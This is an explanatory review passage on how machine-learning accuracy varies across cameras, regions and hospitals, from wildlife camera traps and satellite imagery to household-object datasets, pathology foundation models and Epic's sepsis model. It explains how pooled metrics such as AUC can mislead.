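The choice of labels changed which of two models was more accurate on British wildlife. Fergus compared the European model DeepFaune with a version adapted to British species. The adapted version named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, in 88.8% of images. The original, which does not distinguish red squirrels from grey ones, did so in 56.5%. With broader labels, the original scored 91.4% and the adapted version 88.8%. The 95% interval for the original's lead was 1.8 to 3.3 points when Fergus resampled photo sequences,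 but −0.2 to 4.6 points when he resampled the volunteers who contributed them, a rough substitute for resampling sites. On photographs from 26 volunteers whose images did not overlap with his training archive, the original scored 89.9% and the adapted version 90.5%. The original's pooled lead is therefore weak evidence about which model would do better at a new British site.

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a change of continent. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, was trained on African photographs and scored 84.8% on photographs from Africa but 16.2% on photographs from the United States. The species differ as well as the cameras, so this result is weak evidence of how accuracy changes when a reserve installs another camera nearby.

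### Trends across models at a single camera

The StreamTrap results show how widely one model's accuracy varies between cameras, but not whether a better model would do better at each camera. A model that scores 60% at one camera and 95% at another may have replaced one that scored 40% and 98%. Estimating a per-domain slope, which is how much accuracy at one camera changes as overall accuracy rises, requires testing many models on that camera.

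No published study appears to report such slopes for the cameras in iWildCam. Miller and colleagues tested 129 models on that dataset, but their plots combine all the new cameras. Jeon and colleagues compare BioCLIP 2 (84.3%) with CLIP (72.3%) only by their averages over the StreamTrap cameras. Their fine-tuning results do show accuracy falling at some cameras while the mean rises, but they compare versions of one model before and after local training, not a range of models with increasing ID accuracy. The Japanese study comes closer, but its four models are too few for a reliable slope, and they differ in both their original training and how the team adapted them. Salaudeen and colleagues found falling trends in subsets of the photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, but they searched for those subsets image by image, so the subsets do not correspond to cameras.

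A team that had kept every model's predictions could fill this gap on iWildCam without new photographs, by fitting a separate line for each of the 48 cameras instead of one line for all of them. The slopes at the busiest cameras would be the most informative, because cameras with little activity have too few independent photographs.

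## Accuracy region by region in satellite and household images

Trends across many models are hard to find for single cameras, but researchers have measured them for whole regions. On the FMoW satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy in a model's worst region rises almost linearly with ID accuracy, just as average accuracy does (R² of at least 0.98 for both). Accuracy is lower in the worst region, but better models do better there too, which counts against the idea that a pooled trend usually hides a decline.

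The line for worst-region accuracy is a little less stable than the line for average accuracy. In a follow-up, the team varied the settings, training time and amount of training data for three types of model. R² stayed above 0.99 for average accuracy, but the lower bound for the worst region was only 0.91. The worst region can also differ from model to model, so accuracy could fall in a region where it started high without affecting the line. Even so, a rising minimum is useful evidence, because every region's accuracy is at least that high.

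Published FMoW scores fit this pattern. The first two rows of the table come from Koh and colleagues and from the retrained baseline of Irie and colleagues, and the last two come from Crasto and Rolf. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-region accuracy.

| Method | Average | Worst region | Gap in points | Gap on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 2020 | 53.0 | 32.3 | 20.7 | 0.53 |
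| Standard training, retuned, 2021 | 55.6 | 34.8 | 20.8 | 0.53 |
| Standard training, 2025 | 67.1 | 47.6 | 19.5 | 0.50 |
| Location-aware method, 2025 | 66.6 | 55.8 | 10.8 | 0.28 |

Between 2020 and 2025, average accuracy under standard training rose 14 points and accuracy in the worst region rose 15, so the gap between them barely changed. The location-aware method nearly halved the gap. It has a separate classifier for each continent and combines their predictions using weights that depend on the image's coordinates. It first passes the coordinates through GeoCLIP, a model that learned what different places look like from geotagged Flickr photographs. During training, the location part of the model also learns to predict the continent.

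A much simpler method, which only adds GeoCLIP's description of the place to the image features, raised worst-region accuracy to 52.8% but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the model the image's location.

### Household objects in Europe and Africa

Household photographs gave a less reassuring result. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models, from small networks to the large image-text models of the time, on two collections of photographs of everyday objects. Dollar Street has about 38,000 photographs from 54 countries in four regions, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions. In both, people photographed and labelled objects around their own homes, and each region contributes roughly the same number of images.

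For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, models' pooled accuracy rose by 1.18 points on ImageNet-V2 and by an average of 1.44 points on three harder tests that use drawings, artistic renditions and unusual poses. On Dollar Street it rose by only 0.53 points. A straight line still fitted the Dollar Street results well, with an R² of 0.93, so a plot of pooled accuracy would have shown a clean upward trend.

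All the models did best in Europe and worst in Africa. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. The gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older family of image networks, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in the two regions, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap. The corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points.

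The per-domain slopes are positive for every region in both datasets, so better models tended to do better in each region. The criticism is that Africa's slope on Dollar Street is too shallow.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. Most of the models could choose only from ImageNet's classes, so the team matched each Dollar Street label to the nearest one. "Toilet" became "toilet seat", "roof" became "tile roof" and "drinking water" became "water bottle". Even a model that recognises a squat toilet or an iron roof has no accurate class to choose, and such objects are probably more common in poorer homes. But the labels can't explain the whole gap, because the CLIP models chose from Dollar Street's own labels and still had large gaps.

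Richards and colleagues also tested whether five training techniques meant to make models more robust would narrow the gap, using the same ResNet design for each. Only AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, narrowed it on both datasets, from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE. Larger models and larger training sets did not narrow the gap, although the error bars were too wide to establish a trend.

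Retraining on more representative photographs worked far better. The team kept all but the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer fixed and retrained that layer on Dollar Street's training images.

| Test set | Average before | Average after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5 | 76.8 | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| GeoDE (classes shared with Dollar Street) | 65.4 | 77.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

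The jump on Dollar Street overstates the benefit of retraining, because the retrained layer also learned that dataset's own labels and style of photograph. GeoDE is the fairer test because the model had not trained on any of its images. On GeoDE, average accuracy rose by 11.5 points and the regional gap shrank by two thirds. The last layer only combines features that the rest of the network has already extracted, so the pretrained model must have contained much of the information needed to recognise these objects in Africa.

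### A widening gap without diverging trends

If accuracy in region B is always exactly 0.5 below accuracy in region A on the probit scale, the two trend lines are parallel on that scale, but the gap between the regions can still widen in percentage points.

| Models | Region A | Region B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| Middling | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| Strong | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |

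The gap between the regions is small when both score badly, grows to almost 20 points around 50% accuracy, and shrinks again at high accuracy. A researcher will therefore see region B fall behind when comparing weak models with middling ones, but catch up when comparing middling models with strong ones.

Dollar Street scores in the 2023 study lie in the range where the percentage-point gap between regions widens as accuracy rises. The vision transformer averaged 23.5% before retraining, with a gap of 17.1 points between Europe and Africa. If the two regions were equally far from that average, it scored about 32% in Europe and 15% in Africa, which are 0.57 apart on the probit scale. A weaker model with almost the same probit gap might score 7% in Europe and 2% in Africa. From the weaker model to the stronger one, accuracy rises by 25 points in Europe and 13 in Africa, so the average rises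 by 19 points while the gap grows from 5 points to 17.

These invented figures come close to the three main findings on Dollar Street, so parallel lines could have produced those findings. Richards and colleagues reported that accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe, that average accuracy improved by 18.9 points, and that the gap more than tripled.

They could also explain why GeoDE looked different. The transformer's gap on GeoDE was 4.9 points at an average accuracy of 65.4%, or about 0.13 on the probit scale. A probit gap of that size stays close to 5 points at any average accuracy between 35% and 65%, so accuracy in the two regions would seem to improve at the same rate.

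The calculation undermines the use of a widening gap as evidence that progress works differently in Africa. It does not prove that the real lines were parallel. Richards and colleagues fitted their trends to raw accuracy, and someone would have to refit them on the probit scale, region by region, to find out. The gap in points matters whatever its cause, since a model with a 17-point gap gets 17 more photographs in every hundred wrong in Africa than in Europe.

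Retraining the last layer, by contrast, reduced the gap on both scales. On the probit scale, the Dollar Street gap fell from 0.57 to 0.18, again assuming that the two regions are equally far from the average.

### Training on 100 billion image-text pairs

Later work from Google tested whether much more data would help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, with almost no filtering, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained models of three sizes on each set. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, with pairs from the smaller sets repeated, to separate the effect of more varied data from that of more computing.

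Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs barely changed results on standard Western-centred tests. The largest model's error on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%. The gains on tests of cultural diversity were larger and statistically significant, but most of the improvement was in geolocalisation, the task of identifying where a photograph was taken. The largest model's geolocalisation error on Dollar Street fell by 5.4 points, while its error in recognising objects fell by only 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE.

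Wang and colleagues also reported that the larger dataset reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst groups. The groups are regions for GeoDE and four levels of household income for Dollar Street, so the Dollar Street gaps are not comparable with the regional ones from 2023.

| Test and model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
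|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE by region, small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GeoDE by region, medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE by region, large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Dollar Street by income, small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Dollar Street by income, medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street by income, large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The regional gap on GeoDE narrowed slightly at every model size. With about 10,000 images per region, a gap of this size has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than some of the changes. The small model's gap narrowed partly because its accuracy fell outside Africa. Between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, its accuracy rose by 0.4 points in Africa and fell in all five other regions, including by 0.7 points in Europe. The income gap on Dollar Street hardly changed for the large model and grew slightly for the medium one. With 100 billion pairs, the large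 model scored 66.1% on photographs from the richest homes and 34.1% on those from the poorest.

Increasing model size had the opposite effect from the scaling in the 2023 results. With 100 billion pairs, the small model scored 88.85% in Africa and 93.25% in Europe, and the large one scored 93.60% and 96.25%. The gap fell from 4.4 percentage points to 2.7, but on the probit scale it barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.26. The error rate in Africa was 1.65 times the rate in Europe for the small model and 1.71 times for the large one. The gap therefore shrank, stayed about the same or grew slightly, depending on the measure.

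Developers often filter web data with a model that keeps only the image-text pairs that match well. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on data filtered this way with one trained on the same amount of unfiltered English data. The model trained on filtered data did better on Western-centred tasks but worse on culturally diverse ones, so a developer who judged the filter by ImageNet accuracy would have kept it.

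Better training methods have changed the income gap only slightly. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the successors to Google's SigLIP image-text models, which use an improved training method and a mixture of English and multilingual data. The table compares the two generations on Dollar Street at the same image resolution. The gap is again measured between income groups.

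| Parameters | SigLIP accuracy | SigLIP gap | SigLIP 2 accuracy | SigLIP 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 51.5 | 30.9 | 54.8 | 30.6 |
| 303 million | 52.9 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 30.4 |
| 400 million | 56.3 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| 1 billion | – | – | 57.2 | 28.3 |

SigLIP 2 had a smaller gap than SigLIP in all eight pairs of models matched for size and resolution, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The eight comparisons are not independent evidence because they all used the same photographs. Tschannen and colleagues themselves describe "very minor benefits, or no benefits" by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE.

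They had also filtered the training data to reduce social bias, and this worked well for gender bias. The older 303-million-parameter model associated random objects with men rather than women about 85% of the time, and the newer one did so about 57% of the time. But the filtering did little for the income gap, which fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points at the same resolution.

### Continents are coarse units

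A regional score is itself pooled, so a continent's accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls in a country that supplies few of the images.

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, divided FMoW into countries because they considered the continents too varied internally. They kept the 25 countries or territories with the most training images, 152,196 images in all. For each pair, they trained one model on the first country and another on the second, and tested both on the second. The cost of importing a model is then

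$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{imported}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{local}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{local}}}$$

If the local model is 60% accurate and the imported one 45%, the loss is 25%.

The team wanted to predict this loss without labels. Their method, *optimal transport*, matches one country's images to the other's so that the total difference between matched images is as small as possible. That minimum total is the distance between the countries. The difference between two images can be measured by the physical distance between the places, by appearance, by how a location model such as GeoCLIP represents the places, or by a mixture of these. The table shows how closely each version tracked the loss in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 19 countries in GeoDE.

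| Basis of the distance | FMoW, rank correlation | FMoW, R² | GeoDE, rank correlation | GeoDE, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Appearance of the images | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GeoCLIP's description of the places | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Appearance and GeoCLIP, equally weighted | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Physical distance was the worst predictor on both datasets. On FMoW it explained only 9% of the variation in lost accuracy, so a neighbouring country is not a reliable substitute for the one where a team plans to use its model. In a related experiment on Flickr photographs, the researchers used GeoCLIP distances to choose training countries for a model meant for Brazil. The method picked Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal. If similar countries can be on different continents, continent is a poor way to group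 test results.

The best distance explained less than half of the variation on FMoW, and none explained more than a fifth on GeoDE. A team could use such distances to decide which countries to test first, but would still need to run the tests. Zhang and colleagues also studied models trained on data from a single country, whereas most teams would install a global model. Their results therefore do not show how one global model's accuracy varies between countries, or whether accuracy falls in any country as models improve.

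Dividing the data by country also brings back the problem of small samples. FMoW covers more than 200 countries, and the study kept only the 25 with the most images. GeoDE has photographs from 42 countries, but the 23 that the team dropped contributed only about 560 images in total, an average of 24 each. At a true accuracy of 90%, a score from 24 photographs has a margin of error of 12 points, more than four times the gap between Europe and Africa in Google's largest model.

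## Accuracy hospital by hospital in medical AI

Two hospitals can scan the same kind of tissue with different machines, treat sicker or healthier patients, see a disease often or rarely, and disagree about who has it. Each difference affects a model's score differently, and some change the score even if the model works equally well at both hospitals.

### Scanners and stains

Pathologists dye tissue before examining it, and each laboratory's dyes and scanner give its images a recognisable look. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly Phikon-v2 picks this up. Phikon-v2 is a *foundation model*, a large pretrained model that other teams adapt to their own tasks. The researchers used an algorithm to group the model's internal descriptions of image patches from the five Dutch hospitals in the Camelyon data. On a scale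 where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the presence of tumour at 0.00. The descriptions of patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner lay close together, while those from the other two hospitals, each with its own scanner, lay apart.

A classifier that relies on such features can do well at familiar hospitals and fail at the next one. When Miller and colleagues trained many models on Camelyon17, those with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the unseen hospital. Averaging each model's scores over ten training runs did not reduce this variation, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the unseen one. Training on heavily altered copies of the images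 reduced the variation a lot but did not remove it.

Pooling cannot explain this failure, because there is only one test hospital. In-distribution accuracy would have been almost useless to a hospital choosing among these models.

Pathology models have improved since then, but their features still reveal which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested ten foundation models and found that their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. Classifiers built on these features tended to confuse images of different classes from the same hospital. The paper also introduced a *robustness index*, which measures how far biology outweighs the hospital in determining which images a model treats as similar. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between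 0.463 and 0.877 on a later version of the index, where 1 means full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher.

Filiot and colleagues then fine-tuned ten models to ignore differences in scanners and stains, without using images from the five Camelyon hospitals. The table gives the robustness index on the Camelyon data for six of these models.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
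| Phikon | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Virchow2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| **Mean of all ten** | **0.52** | **0.81** |

Every model improved, and most of the weaker ones nearly caught up with the stronger ones. The researchers, who work for the company that released two of the fine-tuned models, report no loss of performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also found that scores converged near 0.9, but on one dataset similar images predicted the tissue class slightly less well. The index pools hospitals and measures similarity between images, so a high value does not guarantee high accuracy at any particular hospital.

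Still, features that encode the hospital can reduce accuracy. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), accuracy on whole slides fell for most models as the correlation between hospital and diagnosis increased. Two models pretrained on both images and text were the most robust on one breast-cancer dataset. Increasing model size alone seems to help little. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve foundation models were more robust than older networks, but that medium-sized ones did as well as the largest or better.

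### Patient mix

Medical studies usually report the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends on which patients without the disease are included, because some are much easier to rule out than others.

One example is a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested its second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one American network. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two thirds of the visits were emergency visits that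 ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. The model could easily rank most of these patients as low risk.

A hospital with a busy emergency department can report a higher AUC than one that treats mostly severely ill inpatients, even if the model ranks inpatients equally well at both.

### Prevalence and the choice of metric

Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at two hospitals, and that the disease is ten times as common at the first. Its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the medical term for precision, is the share of flagged patients who are really sick:

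$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence, sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy patients the model leaves unflagged.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick and flagged | 160 | 16 |
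| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The AUC is calculated assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread among the sick and the healthy. It does not depend on prevalence, so it is the same at both hospitals. Hospital B has a much lower PPV and slightly higher accuracy. Six out of seven alerts there would be false, although the model separates sick from healthy patients exactly as well as at hospital A.

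Average precision is calculated from positive predictive value, so it also depends on prevalence. Every entry in the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in reading chest X-rays, had higher average precision on images from an outside institution than on those from the internal source. The organisers warned against concluding that the outside images were easier or that the models had generalised. They had selected those images partly by screening reports for disease, which changed the mix of positive and negative cases.

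The AUC has the opposite weakness, since it can stay high when the alerts are unreliable. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a Thai chest X-ray system had an average AUC of 0.994 at its home institution and 0.970 on pooled data from 13 other hospitals. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, the AUC on the pooled data was 0.983, yet the system missed a third of the cases. It still ranked patients well, but the missed cases fell below the threshold for a positive result. Thresholds can also produce too many false alarms. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that thresholds set on one dataset usually gave very high sensitivity but very low specificity on others.

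### Local labels and treatment habits

Hospitals and researchers also define diseases differently. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. Two hospitals that used different definitions could report AUCs 0.09 apart even if the model and the patients were the same.

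Treatment habits can affect a model's accuracy because its input from health records includes what staff have already done. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such fall. Part of the model's measured accuracy may therefore come from suspicions doctors have already acted on, and that part will vary with how promptly a hospital orders tests.

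### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known early study of these problems is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. The neural networks it tested are now old, but its results show a way pooled AUC can mislead that applies to any newer model too.

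| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The model trained on both sources had a pooled AUC of 0.931, well above its AUC at either source. Pooled accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy at the best site, but pooled AUC can, because it also compares patients from different sites:

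$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_d \sum_e p_d\, q_e\, \mathrm{AUC}_{de}$$

In this formula, $p_d$ is site $d$'s share of all sick patients, $q_e$ is site $e$'s share of all healthy patients, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{de}$ is the probability that a sick patient from $d$ scores above a healthy one from $e$.

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. About 73% of the pairs in the pooled test therefore paired a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a model can rank these correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's prevalence, which reached an AUC of 0.861. Given its modest scores within each site, the network must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach 0.931.

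A separate network correctly identified which hospital an image came from for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished inpatient from emergency X-rays every time, because the two departments used different makes of machine. So even one hospital's score is an average over departments and over different forms of the same disease.

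The team then tested the effect of prevalence using training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. When both sources had the same prevalence, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 while the AUC in Indiana fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of its fall is uncertain, but the large gain on pooled data clearly did not carry over there.

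The choice of metric also mattered here. The model trained on both sources had similar AUCs in Indiana and at Mount Sinai. But with thresholds set to catch about 95% of cases at each site, 49% of its positive results were correct at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.3% in Indiana.

### The sepsis model at nine hospitals, and its successor at four

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues published an evaluation at nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the result for each hospital:

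| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

No hospital reached the company's range, and the model was close to useless at the largest one. With so many patients, chance explains almost none of the spread. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is −0.80 across the nine hospitals but only −0.21 without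 hospitals A and B, so the sepsis rate is a poor guide to performance at the other seven.

Patel and colleagues combined these figures with two studies from Michigan and got a mean AUC of 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes the uncertainty in the mean. Five of the 11 results lie outside it, and the spread of the results suggests that the AUC at another hospital could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.80.

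Performance can also vary between hospitals when the reported average is accurate. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, had a mean AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the company's figure of 0.80. In one of those studies, its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals.

The second version of the sepsis model, from 2022, uses a more flexible method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

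| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among analysed encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Oregon is third by AUC but first by PPV, largely because sepsis is more common there. If only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, as at MetroHealth, its PPV would be about 8%.

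The last row of the table reflects a treatment habit. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of all sepsis cases the model caught from 60% at both hospitals to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites with the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 with the new one, so the spread fell from 0.19 to 0.10. On the probit scale, however, the spread shrank by only about a fifth. The new version still misranked pairs of patients more than twice as often at the worst site as at the best. Wong and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the better method from that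 of the local adjustment, because no site tested the new version without the adjustment.

### Overall performance transfers more reliably than fairness

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the many-model approach of "accuracy on the line" to chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models all used a network design from the 2010s but varied in training method, settings and random seed.

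Overall AUC in Boston correlated strongly with overall AUC on the outside data for every task. The researchers also measured the *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model missed disease. They measured it for 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a way of grouping patients, such as by age or race. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap outside ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three more.

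A model trained at Stanford to identify healthy X-rays had almost no gap between the sexes there. On the Boston images, the rate at which it wrongly declared sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Overall performance at a new site can therefore be predictable even when errors increase much more for one group. Selecting models whose features contained less information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps at other sites than selecting models with the smallest gap at the training site.

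The correlations come from external data pooled from the five collections, so the strong trend in overall AUC does not show that AUC rose at every hospital.

### Foundation models on African brain scans

Developers train most medical foundation models on data from Europe and North America. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, July 2026) compared four of these models on African and non-African brain scans. One task was to distinguish people with dementia from healthy people in Nigerian and American data. The other was to outline tumours in scans from sub-Saharan Africa and the Netherlands, scored by the Dice coefficient. This is 1 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

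| Task and model | African data | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia (AUC), BrainIAC | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Dementia (AUC), 3DINO | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Dementia (AUC), MedSAM2 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dementia (AUC), Medical-SAM2 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Tumours (Dice), MedSAM2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Tumours (Dice), 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Tumours (Dice), BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Tumours (Dice), Medical-SAM2 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

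The best model for each task did better on the African scans, and the weakest did worse. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the models have no inherent bias against African patients and that the main obstacle is the lack of African data. Adding 625 scans to the 75 Dutch training scans raised a conventional network's Dice score from 0.62 to 0.82, a larger difference than any between the two columns.

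The evidence is too limited to settle the question. The Nigerian dataset has only 50 people, and those with dementia differ so much in age from the healthy people that a model could score well by estimating age. For most tests, the team also trained part of the model on scans from the same dataset it was tested on. These tests show how well a hospital could adapt a model with local scans, but not how well a model adapted elsewhere would work there. MedSAM2 needed no training to outline tumours, but the team gave it a box around each tumour, drawn from the expert's outline.

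### Local validation and the small hospital

Wong and colleagues and Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to test these tools on their own patients. The sepsis results support this advice. The company's figures did not predict the AUC of 0.54 at hospital A, and the threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, even after local adjustment. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses far too many alerts.

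Small hospitals may have too few cases for such a test. Dutta and colleagues studied a network that includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals. Together, the two had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest definition and 19 under the narrowest. The Thai evaluation included only 118 cases of atelectasis across 13 hospitals, an average of about nine each. With nine cases, a sensitivity of 67% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

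For AUC, the number of sick patients is the main constraint. If healthy patients far outnumber the $n_+$ sick ones, a common approximation for the standard error of an AUC of $A$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx A\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{(1+A)\,n_+}}$$

At an AUC of 0.85, the margin of error is 0.11 with 20 cases, 0.07 with 50 and 0.03 with 200. A hospital with 50 cases cannot tell a good model from a slightly better one, but it can detect a serious failure. A measured AUC of 0.54 would have an interval from about 0.46 to 0.62, far below the range Epic reported. False alarms are even easier to measure because measuring them requires only healthy patients, and even a small hospital has thousands.

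A sepsis model may also rank patients best at small hospitals. Lyons and colleagues suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC under the research definition was 0.89 at the small critical access hospitals and 0.88 at the academic ones. But sepsis was much rarer at the small hospitals, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.12 there, compared with 0.25 at the academic hospitals. Staff at the small hospitals would therefore face more false alerts for each real case.

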